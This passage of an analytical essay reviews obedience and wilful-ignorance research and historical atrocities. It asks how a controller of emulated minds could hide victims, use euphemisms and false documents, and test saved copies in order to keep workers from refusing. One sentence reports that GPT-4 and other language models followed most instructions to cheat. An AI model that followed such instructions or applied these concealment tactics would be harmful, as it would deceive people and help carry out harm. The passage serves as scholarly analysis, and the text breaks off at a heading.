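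Moving the learner out of the room raised full obedience from 71% to 88%. The effect of distance still appears when participants are randomly assigned, though it is smaller than the gap between Milgram's conditions, perhaps because the sessions stopped so early. Most people obeyed up to 150 volts even with the victim beside them, so a controller would gain less by moving the victim away.

### A victim everyone knew was fake

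*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) replaced the learner with a computer-generated woman. The 34 participants, staff and students at University College London, wore 3D glasses and sat in a room whose walls and floor were screens. The woman appeared life-sized behind a window. She was clearly not a real person, and the participants all knew that no one was receiving shocks.

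Twenty-three participants could see and hear the woman throughout. She showed increasing discomfort, shouted "Stop the experiment!" about a third of the way through, and slumped forward after the nineteenth of 20 shocks. The other 11 saw her for a few seconds during introductions, then a partition closed and her answers appeared as text. The researchers assigned people to the two groups arbitrarily, without formal randomisation.

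All 11 people with the hidden learner gave all 20 shocks, as did 17 of the 23 with the visible learner. Of the other six, three stopped after 19 shocks and one each after 18, 16 and 9. The researchers later asked everyone whether they had wanted to stop before the end, and counted anyone who had stopped early as a yes. In the visible group 12 of 23 had wanted to stop, compared with 1 of 11 in the hidden group, and all of them gave their negative feelings about what was happening as the reason.

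The difference in wanting to stop is statistically significant (p = 0.0097). The withdrawals alone are weaker evidence. If hiding the learner made no difference, the chance that all six withdrawals among the 34 participants would fall in the visible group is about 7.5% (one-sided Fisher's exact test). Slater and colleagues left out a participant in the visible group who stopped after five shocks. Counting that person would lower the chance to about 5%. Five of the 12 who wanted to stop said they knew Milgram's study well, but this knowledge had no significant effect in the analysis.

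Heart rates also differed between the groups. In the visible group, the average rose from 70 beats a minute before the task to 78 by the end, while in the hidden group it rose at first and then fell back. When the learner did not answer the second-to-last question, people who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before calling the answer incorrect, compared with 7 seconds for people who could not. Eight people in the visible group read the question out again. These reactions made no sense if people were acting only on what they knew, and some of them seemed aware of this. They said they had to keep reassuring themselves that nothing real was happening, and could continue only on that basis.

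The hidden learner never protested, so the partition removed her face, her voice and her demand to stop all at once, and the result cannot isolate the effect of seeing a victim. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what would have happened if she had protested by text, or if participants had heard her without seeing her. In a pilot, they showed three people a learner who gave no sign of discomfort, and one claimed to see some anyway. The hidden group resembles Milgram's silent pilot more than his voice experiment, and like the silent pilot it produced full obedience.

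The virtual experiment also complicates Packer's finding. Everyone in the analysed visible group gave the next shock immediately after the learner first shouted to stop, although the excluded participant left at about that point in the script. Perhaps people are less swayed by a demand to be released when it comes from a character who has no rights, but are still affected by the character's visible distress.

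This is some of the closest evidence available for emulations, because the participants encountered the victim entirely through software. It suggests that telling a worker "these people are only simulated" would be a poor substitute for hiding them. Half of Slater's participants who could see the learner wanted to stop, even though they knew it was simulated. But leaving such an experiment is not refusal in the sense that matters here, because no one thought a real person was being wronged. The participants may just have wanted an unpleasant ten minutes to end. Such distress could still disrupt a worker's output, so a controller would have a reason to hide the victim even where conscience was not at stake.

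### Caring about the victim and obeying anyway

Milgram eventually explained his results by an "agentic state", in which people focus so closely on an authority's wishes that they stop noticing the consequences of their actions. If he was right, hiding those consequences would achieve little, because obedient people would already be overlooking them.

Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, tested this with 40 male students who each sat facing a virtual male learner. The students read out the possible answers, and the researchers measured whether they said the correct one louder, which would help the learner avoid a shock. Students who had to give shocks emphasised the correct answer more than a control group of 20 who read the same words in an empty virtual room. Six of the 40 withdrew. The rest, on average,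 were trying to help the learner while continuing to shock him. The researchers recruited the control group afterwards, and its members were about five years older, so the comparison is imperfect. But the result agrees with the long waits in the 2006 study and with the sweating and trembling that Milgram saw in his volunteers.

Seeing the victim therefore seems to produce concern much more reliably than it produces refusal. A clerk who could see the camp might work slowly, look for mistakes in the files that would get people off the list, and sleep badly, but still approve most of the names. Hiding the camp from him would prevent this foot-dragging as well as the occasional outright refusal.

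Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) offer a different explanation, engaged followership, in which people continue because they identify with the authority and its goals. They argue that Milgram's volunteers thought science was worth some unpleasantness and took the experimenter as their guide in a hard choice. In *Scientific American*, they point to Burger's replication, in which every subject who heard "You have no other choice, you must go on" refused. If people merely followed orders, the most direct order should have worked best.

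That argument is weaker than it sounds, because the experimenter used the fourth prod only after the first three had failed, so anyone who heard it was already among the most reluctant. The experimental support is also mixed. Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues asked half their students to write about what was good about science and what they had in common with scientists. These students seemed to help the learner slightly more and hesitated longer before the last shocks, but reported less stress. The researchers had no firm prediction beforehand and say their results do not confirm engaged followership. Still, the finding that people can care about the victim and the experiment at once is hard to reconcile with the agentic state.

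If engaged followership is right, a cause that the clerk believes in could keep him working even when he can see the victims. But Milgram gave participants the same cause in every condition, and refusals still rose as the learner came closer. Giving the clerk a cause and hiding the victims probably work best together, because someone who believes in the work and never hears from its victims has no occasion to weigh the work against the harm to them.

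### Did the volunteers believe it?

All of this assumes that Milgram's volunteers thought the shocks were real. Milgram reported that nearly all did. When asked how painful the last few shocks had been for the learner, they gave an average rating of 13.42 out of 14, where 14 meant "extremely painful". Later researchers have been less sure. Haslam and colleagues say that many participants seemed sceptical, and that Milgram's own notes suggest some conditions were hard to take seriously. They had no measure of participants' belief to include in their analysis.

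A volunteer who saw through the deception had no reason to refuse, so his obedience isn't evidence about conscience. Such doubt would inflate every obedience rate in the table. It could also distort the comparison between conditions. A learner who sits in the same room and flinches may be more convincing than a recorded voice from behind a wall, so people may have stopped more often with him nearby partly because they were more certain that he was real.

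This would change the explanation of the distance effect, but concealment would be no less useful to a controller, who could remove sights and sounds to make the clerk doubt that anyone is suffering. Belief also cannot fully explain the effect, because in the virtual experiment, people who were certain that the learner was fake still reacted differently depending on whether they could see her.

### Distance and knowledge

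When Milgram moved the learner out of the room, he changed both how far away the victim was and how much the teacher knew about him. Military aircraft show that these can vary separately, because a remote victim is not always hidden. The crew of an armed drone may sit thousands of miles from their target, yet watch him on a screen beforehand and see the wreckage afterwards. The crew of a bomber over a city at night is only a few miles from its victims but sees almost nothing of them. If distance itself weakens conscience, drone crews should find killing easier than bomber crews do, whereas if knowledge of the victim matters instead, they should find it harder. Comparing how often the two crews refuse would not show which explanation is right, because air forces select and train their crews, and both crews usually believe that they are attacking an enemy.

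Milgram's experiments hint that refusal may depend more on new evidence of the victim's distress than on closeness alone. When the teacher had to hold the learner's hand on the plate, the two were as close as possible, but the teacher learned little that he could not already see from across the room. Full obedience dropped from 16 to 12 of 40, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Obedience dropped more when the teacher could first hear the learner's reactions and when he could first see the learner, but both changes brought the victim nearer as well as giving the teacher new evidence.

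The distinction matters more for an emulation than for a soldier. An emulated clerk is near or far from a labor camp only in the scene that the controller renders. The controller could put a prisoner across the desk from him or reduce the same prisoner to a line of text. If apparent distance were enough to prevent refusal, the controller could tell the clerk the whole truth and just keep the camp off his screen. The evidence does not justify relying on this. About a third of Milgram's teachers refused when the learner was behind a wall but they could hear him. Refusal disappeared only when they got no response from the other room, and even then the evidence covers a single session with a stranger's life at stake and a respected university in charge.

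These percentages also describe groups of people, but a controller who owns one emulated virologist needs to know what she in particular would do. If 65% of a group obey, each member doesn't necessarily have a 65% chance of obeying. The controller could find out by putting a saved copy of her through staged situations of the kind Shulman lists, removing more evidence from the scene each time until she stopped refusing.

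## Do people avoid learning what would make them refuse?

Milgram controlled how much his volunteers saw and heard, but people at work often limit what they learn themselves, by not reading a report or not asking a question. Wilful ignorance means choosing not to learn something, though it would be easy to learn, because knowing it would create a moral obligation. If this is common, a controller would have less to hide. He could put the truth about the labor camp in a folder on the clerk's virtual desk, tell the clerk he was free to open it, and count on him not to.

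### A question mark and a button

Most research on the subject uses a game played for a few dollars, which Dana, Weber and Kuang introduced in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). A player chooses between two options that determine how much he and an anonymous stranger are paid. The stranger has no say in the choice.

| Option | Player gets | Stranger gets, if their interests conflict | Stranger gets, if their interests align |
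|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In the full-information condition, the player knows that his interests conflict with the stranger's and that giving up one dollar would bring the stranger four. In the hidden-information condition, their interests are equally likely to conflict or not, and question marks cover the stranger's payments. The player can reveal these payments for free by clicking a button.

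A player who doesn't click might as well take A, since it pays him a dollar more and the stranger gets $3 on average either way. The moral choice is therefore whether to click. If he clicks and then picks the option that is best for the stranger, he gives up 50 cents on average and raises the stranger's average payment from $3 to $5.

Grossman and Hua (2025) report in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* that 44% of players in the original experiment chose without looking. Players were less generous than in the full-information condition. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind version, described in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. Grossman and Hua pooled 14 studies that used the game and found that 1,492 of 3,332 people (45%) stayed ignorant, though the share in individual studies ranged from 16% to 73%.

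*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) covered a wider range of variations on the game, with 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. It found that 40% of people avoided the information, and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it. The pattern extends beyond Western students. *Reluctant altruism* (Vu and Molho, 2025) describes an experiment with 7,978 people in 20 countries, where the average gap was 20 points.

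On these figures, the clerk would probably open the folder. If a controller had a hundred clerks, 40 might avoid learning about the camp, but the other 60 would know and could tell their colleagues. Milgram's experiment with two rebels suggests that even a few open refusals could do the controller a lot of damage.

### Why people don't click

Vu and colleagues think that people avoid the information largely to protect their self-image. A player can take the extra dollar and still think of himself as fair if he never learns whether taking it hurts someone else. Part of the evidence is that players who clicked to get the information were more generous than players who received it without asking. If people failed to click only because they weren't paying attention, those who did click should have been no more generous. Vu and Molho conclude that inattention cannot be the whole explanation.

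But selfish players could produce the same difference. Someone who would take the six dollars in any case has no reason to click, so when he doesn't, he isn't trying to avoid the information.

Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tried to separate the motives by giving the same 878 people three kinds of decision over ten days. In one kind, participants divided money between themselves and a charity. In another, they divided it between two charities, and one option was fairer while the other paid out more in total. The third kind was also between charities, but one option was simply better. Each decision came once with all payments visible and once with some hidden behind a button.

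People sometimes avoid information even when their own money isn't at stake and they have no selfishness to excuse. When choosing between a fair and an efficient donation, 20% of participants left the payments hidden, compared with 23% when their own money was involved. Even when one option was simply better, 13% didn't look. Some people apparently avoid information because they dislike hard choices, and others because they aren't paying attention.

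Of the participants who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, a third did so in every kind of decision, which suggests inattention, and 19% did so only when the choice was hard. Another 41% did so only when they stood to gain, but many of these were selfish even when they could see everything. Only 21% of those who stayed ignorant, or about one in twenty of all participants, fitted the self-image account completely, by staying ignorant only when they stood to gain and being generous only when they could see the result.

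The estimate may be too low. Tho Pesch and colleagues inferred motives from patterns of behavior, and a person who habitually ignores buttons may still welcome an excuse when his own money is involved. Less generous participants were also more likely to drop out, and people looked more often as the study went on. Still, the result weakens the common interpretation of the game, that nearly everyone who doesn't click is protecting his self-image.

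For a controller, the two clerks differ in what would make them open the folder. An inattentive clerk might open it as soon as a colleague mentioned it, while one who wanted an excuse might leave it shut for years and find reasons not to discuss it.

### Arranging for people not to look

Small features of the screen change how many people look, and an emulation's controller would design all of them. Grossman and Hua report that far fewer players stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively whether to look, and fewer still when the program revealed the payments unless they objected. In another experiment, ignorance fell when players decided whether to look before moving to a separate screen to choose an option. People also look less when information costs more and when they are short of time. A controller could put the folder behind a slow request form and give the clerk a tight quota.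 Hanson's short-lived copies would have little time for background reading even without a quota.

None of this requires a lie, but the effects are unreliable. Screen layout had a large effect in one set of experiments and almost none in another. Grossman and Hua also list studies that found no effect with Norwegian participants, with donations, and in settings built on trust, although other studies with donations did find one. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* suggests that some studies may find no effect because people who don't see taking a bribe as a serious breach of the rules have less need of an excuse. If the clerk's whole office thinks arresting dissidents is normal, he may read the folder with interest and carry on working.

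Some people are more likely than others to avoid the facts. In the study by tho Pesch and colleagues, 61% of participants were generous whether or not they could avoid the facts, and 19% were selfish in both cases. The 17% who switched from generous to selfish when they could stay ignorant had middling scores on a measure of concern for others. The committed altruists, who most resemble the person a controller needs to deceive, mostly chose to learn the facts.

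In the 20-country experiment, however, people who were more prone to guilt were more generous in every condition. Having the option to stay ignorant also affected their generosity more. Someone whose conscience works mainly through guilt may therefore have a stronger reason to avoid finding out. A controller would have to learn which kind of conscience the clerk has, perhaps by giving a saved copy a staged version of the choice.

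### Excusing what one already knows

In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999), the psychologist Albert Bandura argues that people avoid cruelty largely because they expect to condemn themselves for it. This self-condemnation has to be activated, and people can prevent that in many ways, including looking away, while keeping their moral standards. He groups these methods, all of which the clerk could use, by whether they change how a person sees the act, their own part in it, its consequences or the victims.

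| What changes | Mechanism | What the clerk might think |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Moral justification | The arrests protect the country |
| | Euphemistic labelling | I process transfers |
| | Advantageous comparison | The rebels do far worse |
| His own part | Displacement of responsibility | The minister ordered it |
| | Diffusion of responsibility | Forty of us handle every file |
| The consequences | Minimising, ignoring or misconstruing them | The camp can't be as bad as people say |
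| The victims | Dehumanization | They aren't like us |
| | Blame | They brought it on themselves |

In most rows the clerk knows that he is sending people to a camp. People who morally disengage mostly do so while knowing the facts, and only a false belief about the act, its consequences or the victims would amount to full concealment. A controller could still encourage disengagement by choosing the words on the screen, the comparisons in the news and the number of colleagues who appear to share the work.

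Bandura considers moral justification, euphemism and flattering comparison the most powerful set, because together they can turn self-condemnation into pride. He also observes that a good functionary needs a strong sense of duty toward his superiors but no sense of accountability for what his work does to other people. Someone who disowned all responsibility would work only when supervised. Deception would suit a controller well, since a deceived functionary can be conscientious about every detail of the job.

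Bandura cites, without figures, a 1975 experiment by Edward Diener and colleagues in which people behaved much more cruelly when the experimenters gave assaults a harmless name than when they called them aggression. The finding is more about softening an act than hiding it, because a person carrying out an assault can see what he is doing, whatever anyone calls it. The clerk sees only the words, so a label such as "transfer" could hide the act from him entirely. The official euphemisms of Nazi Germany raise the same question of who knew what the words meant.

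The evidence on dehumanization is similarly hard to interpret. Webber (2014), in *The Role of Target “Humanness” on Killing*, notes that earlier studies linked dehumanizing people to violence against them, but that weaknesses in those studies leave it unclear which causes which. People may come to despise those they are already hurting. The effect may also depend on the type of violence, as the title of Chicago Policy Review's *How Our Perceptions of Victims’ Humanity Increases Some Violence, But Not All* indicates.

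An emulation's controller could go beyond insults and tell the clerk that the people on the list were characters in a simulation. If he believed it, the lie would conceal from him that they were real. If he only half believed it, he would have an excuse of the kind Bandura describes, but he might also feel some of the unease that Slater's participants felt about their virtual victim.

### Asking for results without naming the means

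People can also keep their distance from a wrong by leaving the details to someone else. Bandura recalls the secretary of state in the Iran-Contra affair who instructed a presidential adviser, "Just tell me what I need to know." Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested a small version of this. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so inflating a roll paid. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program report for them. They instructed it in one of three ways:

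- They wrote rules, stating which number the program should report for each possible roll.
- They picked a set of example reports for the program to learn from. One set was honest, one contained some cheating, and one reported a six every time.
- They turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. The share fell to 75% with rules, 50% with example data and 15% with the dial. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same figures.

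The dial makes the drop look somewhat larger than it is, because Köbis and colleagues counted only one of its seven settings as honest and treated a move of a single notch as partial cheating. Their main findings held when they measured the size of the inflation instead. When the researchers showed the example data to a separate group, the most common predictions of what the program would do were correct. Participants seem to have known roughly what they were asking for even when their instructions were vague, and to have found it easier to ask when they didn't have to say it explicitly.

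Other participants received written instructions from someone else. When the instructions were to cheat as much as possible, these people followed only about 25 to 40% of them across the die game and a tax game, although they would have earned money by obeying. GPT-4 and three other language models from the same period followed about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game.

A controller who wrote "approve the dissidents for the camp" would therefore be giving the clerk the sort of order that people often refuse. It might work better to give the clerk a target, such as fewer security incidents by spring, and let ordinary software turn it into a list of names that the clerk would never need to see. But this plan works only if the harmful step needs no human judgment, in which case the controller has less need of a human mind. It would not work with the virologist if the controller wanted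 her expertise for the harmful step itself.

### Suspicion and complete deception

All this evidence involves small stakes. The player keeps a dollar that a stranger could have turned into four, and the cheat earns at most 60 cents. *Expressive voting versus information avoidance* describes an experiment about climate policy in which the effect of avoiding information seemed stronger when payoffs differed little, which is a reason to doubt that it would extend to labor camps. But Grossman and Hua report that people are more willing to look when being fair costs them less, so a clerk who expected his controller to replace him for refusing would have more reason to keep the folder shut. No experiment has combined a large harm with a large penalty for refusing.

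A player who doesn't click also knows there is an even chance that he is depriving a stranger of four dollars. He can live with that, but few decent people could live with an even chance that their signature sends someone to starve. Wilful ignorance excuses a person only while what he suspects is tolerable. A controller who relied on it for serious crimes would still have to keep the clerk's suspicions mild, by hiding most of the truth or supplying a reassuring story.

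The fully deceived clerk suspects nothing, so he has nothing to avoid, and the 40% figure doesn't apply to him. If he is curious, he will open the folder, so the controller will need to have filled it with false documents good enough to satisfy him. Relying on a clerk to leave the folder shut needs no preparation, and the folder can hold the truth, but this fails with most people. False documents may work with anybody, provided every page is convincing.

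The two clerks would also probably react differently to learning the truth. The one who looked away knows where to find it, so he can look whenever his conscience troubles him, and he may then act on what he learns. Vu and Molho describe an experiment in which people avoided watching unfair treatment because they would have felt obliged to punish it. When the experimenters made them watch, those who usually avoided it tended to punish. This suggests that looking away can postpone a moral response without eliminating it. But those people had only avoided being witnesses, whereas the clerk would have approved hundreds of names. To refuse now, he would have to admit that he had suspected something all along, and he might find it easier to decide that the prisoners deserved it. The dollar game ends with the player's choice, so it cannot show how often people justify themselves this way.

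The deceived clerk has no such admission to make, because he did harm without suspecting it and has not spent months building excuses. He would learn about the victims and the deception at the same moment, and would probably refuse outright, or sabotage the work if he could. This is conjecture, since the experiments did not include anyone in his position. He would also find out only if the controller made a mistake, because he has no reason to go looking.

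A mistake does not necessarily end the deception, however. When the clerk notices that two files contradict each other, he becomes suspicious for the first time, but he can choose not to follow it up. Some people would ask about the files at once. Others would decide the contradiction was probably a typing error and go on to the next name, which would give the controller time to correct the record.

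## Did concealment keep historical perpetrators from refusing?

Governments have asked many officials to send real people to camps, which experimenters cannot ask of volunteers. Courts and historians have spent decades trying to establish what those officials knew, and most of the argument concerns Nazi Germany. On a familiar view, ordinary people helped to murder about six million Jews because each handled a small part of the job, never saw a victim and used harmless words for the killing. If so, someone controlling what an emulation perceives would only be perfecting a method that has already worked on a huge scale.

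### Timetables, telegrams and lists

Raul Hilberg gave this view much of its factual basis in *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961), which followed the killing through ministries, police offices and railways. In *Ordinary Men*, an excerpt from his book about a German police battalion, the historian Christopher Browning (2024) describes the "desk murderers" in such accounts. They confiscated property, scheduled trains, drafted laws, sent telegrams or compiled lists (more or less the clerk's job), and could do all this as routine without confronting the killing.

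But an official who never confronts a fact may still know it. In Claude Lanzmann's film *Shoah* (1985), Hilberg goes through a railway order for trains to Treblinka, a death camp in occupied Poland. The order shows the trains arriving full and leaving empty, and it is not even stamped "secret". A railwayman who worked from it had much of what he needed to guess the truth, though like the clerk with his northern transfers, he may never have worked it out. It is hard to establish how many railwaymen did, because after the war they had good reason to deny it.

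Writers who stress euphemism usually cite Hannah Arendt. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), her report on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportations of Jews, she described the "language rules" that had officials write "evacuation" and "special treatment" when they meant killing. She thought these rules left officials aware of what they were doing but stopped them from connecting it with what they had always called murder.

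An episode from 1943 supports her view. Himmler's office told the SS statistician Richard Korherr to replace "special treatment" in a report on the fate of Europe's Jews with wording about people passing through the camps. The old phrase had apparently become too easy to understand. A euphemism can mislead only outsiders if everyone in the office knows what it means.

The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman argued in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989) that modern organisations put so many steps between an official and a victim that the official's moral feelings are never aroused. Bauman relied heavily on Milgram's experiments, so his argument applies them to history and can't count as separate evidence for them.

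### Lies to victims, lies to the public

Many of the Nazis' lies were meant for the victims or the public rather than for the people doing the killing. Guards told people on their way to the gas chambers that they were going to take showers, to make them easier to move. When the regime killed disabled patients in Germany, it sent their families false death certificates. It stopped the central gassing programme in August 1941, after news of the killings had spread and a bishop had denounced them from the pulpit. Historians disagree about how much the protests influenced that decision, and the killing continued by other means.

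Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, discussed the extermination of the Jews with perpetrators while hiding it from the public. On 4 October 1943, he told SS generals in Posen that he would for once speak openly about it. He said most of them knew what it was to see a hundred corpses lying together, or five hundred, or a thousand. He praised them for having remained decent and told them never to speak of the extermination in public. Two days later he was similarly frank with the Nazi Party's regional leaders. Some historians suspect he wanted to make sure that none of his listeners could claim ignorance if Germany lost.

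Eichmann also knew about the killings. He had watched a mass shooting and seen people killed in a gas van. Arendt took him for a shallow careerist who never thought about what he was doing. Bettina Stangneth, in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), drew a different picture of him from the long interviews he gave to a fellow Nazi in Argentina in 1957. In them he said he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews. He may have said this to please his listeners, but he may also have tailored his testimony to the court in Jerusalem.

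Himmler's generals and Eichmann are poor evidence about decent people, though, because they resemble the willing candidate whom Shulman's ruler would copy. Men whom nobody had selected are better evidence about people who might have refused.

### The men at Józefów

Reserve Police Battalion 101 had about 500 men, most from Hamburg. They were dock workers, truck drivers, waiters and salesmen, 39 years old on average and too old for the front. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party, but all had grown up before it came to power, in one of the least Nazified cities in Germany. Prosecutors interrogated 210 of them in the 1960s and early 1970s. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) uses these records to reconstruct the battalion's first massacre.

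Around 11 July 1942 the battalion received orders to go to Józefów, a Polish village with about 1,800 Jews, send the young men to a work camp and shoot everyone else, about 1,500 women, children and old people. The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told his officers the day before the operation. One of them, a reserve lieutenant who owned a lumber business, said he could not take part in shooting unarmed women and children, and received another assignment. The men heard nothing about the plan, except that a captain promised some of them an "extremely interesting task".

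The men climbed into trucks at about two in the morning. At dawn, outside the village, Trapp told them with tears in his eyes what they were there to do. He said he did not like the orders either, and that it might help to remember the bombs falling on women and children in Germany. Some witnesses recalled him adding that these Jews had supported the partisans. Then he said any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out. After a pause one man did, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and another ten or twelve came forward.

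So about one man in forty refused when told the facts and given the chance to leave. Browning estimates that in the end 10% of the men, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers. Most of the men who dropped out at Józefów did so after the roundup had begun. Several asked for other work when the battalion doctor showed them where to aim. Others shot one or two people and couldn't go on. One asked to stop when his second victim turned out to be a German, a mother from Kassel who was there with her daughter. Another missed on purpose in the fourth round, ran into the forest and vomited. A few stayed around the trucks and tried to look busy.

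Knowing what the order meant therefore produced much less refusal than carrying it out. This fits what Slater's virtual experiment suggested about seeing the victim. It is less clear how much of the refusal came from conscience. Many of the men said that they were too weak or that their nerves had failed. They may have felt only revulsion, or this may have been the only way to object in front of their comrades without accusing them. Their statements also come from criminal investigations some twenty years later, when a man who had shot all day was unlikely to say that he had thought it right.

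Trapp's offer was also a poor test of whether informed men would refuse. They had a few moments to decide, in public, after a night without sleep, and he described refusal as being for those who weren't strong enough. The lieutenant had a whole evening to think. If the men had known a day earlier, more of them might have found an excuse, or more might have got used to the idea. Fear of punishment explains less than defendants claimed. Browning reports that in 45 years of trials, nobody documented a case of anyone suffering dire punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

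Daniel Goldhagen read many of the same interrogations for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and concluded that the men killed because they hated Jews, while Browning puts more weight on the pressure to conform. On either reading, the men knew what they were doing. No one had picked them for the killing. Browning calls them the "dregs" of the available manpower and thinks the SS leader in the district probably just assumed, correctly, that whatever battalion he got would do.

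Dividing the work mattered more later. After Józefów the battalion mostly drove Jews out of ghettos and onto trains to Treblinka, and auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did much of the worst of it. Browning was struck by how detached the policemen were when they described the deportations, as though they had hardly taken part. They must have had a good idea of what happened to Jews whom the SS took away, since they had shot 1,500 themselves. But the arrangement kept the killing out of their sight and gave them a smaller part in it, and that seems to have been enough to keep most of them at work.

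Browning also found that some men shot people when assigned to but let others go when nobody was watching. An emulation would not have this opportunity, because its controller could watch everything it did.

### One physicist leaves Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, offers a clearer case of a fact changing someone's conduct. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the laboratory at Los Alamos with a British team in early 1944. He knew what he was building and what it would do to a city. He had joined because he feared Hitler would get the bomb first.

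In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir, Rotblat recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, since the Soviet Union was an ally and thousands of its people were dying every day fighting Germany, but he stayed for most of the year. Towards the end of 1944, an American intelligence mission found evidence in Strasbourg that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he asked to leave. He later told the physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who wrote about it in The New York Review of Books, that he decided to leave because of this news and not because of Groves's remark.

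Rotblat already held almost all of the six beliefs. He knew that he was helping to make the bomb and that it would kill people who had not consented to it and mostly did not deserve it. He came to believe that the work was unjustified only when the German threat disappeared. A controller could probably have kept him working with a few false reports of German progress, without disguising the bomb as a power station. Deceiving him this way would have been hard at Los Alamos, where he owned a radio that could pick up the BBC and Niels Bohr came to his room at eight in the morning to listen to the news, but an emulation would have no such independent source of news.

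OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US government history, calls Rotblat the only wartime scientist to leave Los Alamos for moral reasons. Some of his colleagues may not have heard about Strasbourg, but they could all have read in the newspapers that Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, more than two months before the first test on 16 July, and they kept working. Rotblat says that many of them had joined for the same reason he had. When he asked why they stayed, the most common answer was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and would debate the bomb's use after the test. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some were afraid for their careers. He thought most had no scruples about it at all. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, adds Richard Feynman's rueful explanation that in the rush he forgot to think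 about why he had joined.

The security officers did hide one thing from these colleagues, Rotblat's reason for leaving. They forbade him to reveal it and, according to Bernstein, threatened to arrest him if he did. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. If Milgram's two rebels are any guide, a colleague's walkout was probably the most dangerous fact the officers had to hide. We can't tell whether the secrecy made a difference, but the reasons Rotblat heard from the others don't suggest that they were waiting for somebody else to leave first.

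There was more dissent at the project's laboratory in Chicago, where people knew much the same about the bomb as those at Los Alamos but had largely finished their part of the work. Byers describes how the younger scientists held seminars on the bomb's future although the Army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes. In June 1945 seven members of the laboratory signed the Franck Report, which urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. Their director had told senior staff that a committee was advising on the matter, but apparently not that it would recommend immediate use. Time and conversation are therefore likelier reasons for the difference than knowledge of the weapon, and a controller could limit both without lying to the clerk.

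### A general says no

In November 2025, someone posted a six-hour recording of a secret Chinese court-martial online. The defendant was Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based about 90 miles from Beijing, in 1989. Students had occupied Tiananmen Square for weeks, the leadership had decided on martial law, and Xu was to send in 15,000 troops. According to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025), the independent historian Wu Renhua checked the recording's details and considers it authentic, and two other historians of the protests saw no reason to doubt it.

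Xu's superiors were fairly open with him. In Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), an English version of the proceedings, he tells the judges that he left his hospital bed on 18 May to attend a meeting at military headquarters. He says his superiors told him the number of troops and armored vehicles, and when he asked what the order meant by "other weapons", they said heavy machine guns. He replied that the protests were a political matter and needed a political solution, that good and bad people were mixed together in the crowd, and that whoever carried out such a task badly would be a sinner in history. He also told his superiors that they had appointed him and could dismiss him.

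Nobody had yet been shot. Xu had a soldier's idea of what happens when armed troops meet a crowd, but no secret information about a massacre. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) reports that he had also seen the protests himself on an earlier visit to Beijing. Other commanders received much the same orders, and nearly all complied. Seven retired generals signed a letter against using force, but they commanded no troops they could withhold.

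The trial recording makes General Xu Qinxian's refusal less clear-cut than legend had it. Jacobs and Buckley quoted him as telling a historian he would rather be beheaded than be a criminal in the eyes of history. At the trial he said that his army ought to carry out the order but that he personally did not want to take part. He passed the order on by telephone. Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, shows that his fellow officers persuaded him to change his mind the next day and that he began giving instructions for the march, unaware that the leadership had decided the night before to remove him. According to the indictment, translated in Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025), he never told his superiors he was willing. Torigian thinks he may have hoped to make the leadership reconsider, feared being blamed for a disaster, or made a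 moral choice without calculating at all. The court sentenced him to five years in prison.

The leaders told Xu what he was to do, but they tried to limit what the commanders heard from each other. They gave the order orally. They summoned Xu alone, and Wu suspects that they wanted to keep the generals from sharing their doubts. After Xu refused, they cut him off from his officers, and Deng Xiaoping and his allies disconnected many of the telephones senior officials used to talk to each other. Word still got out almost at once. Soldiers heard that the officers of the 38th had resigned together, and the army had to assemble those officers to denounce Xu and pledge obedience.

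Milgram's rebels encouraged others to refuse, but after Xu's refusal the 38th, under its new commander, became notorious for shooting its way into the city. A former army driver says in Radio Free Asia's *Former PLA Military Driver Recalls 38th Army Commander's Massacre Rebellion* that the new leaders carried out the orders with particular resolve to show their determination. He is one witness, but the explanation is plausible. Milgram's rebels sat down on the other side of the room and nothing happened to them, whereas Xu's officers were all under suspicion because of his refusal. A controller might sometimes do better to show the clerk a colleague's refusal than to hide it, provided the clerk also saw what happened to the colleague.

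### Told that it was an exercise

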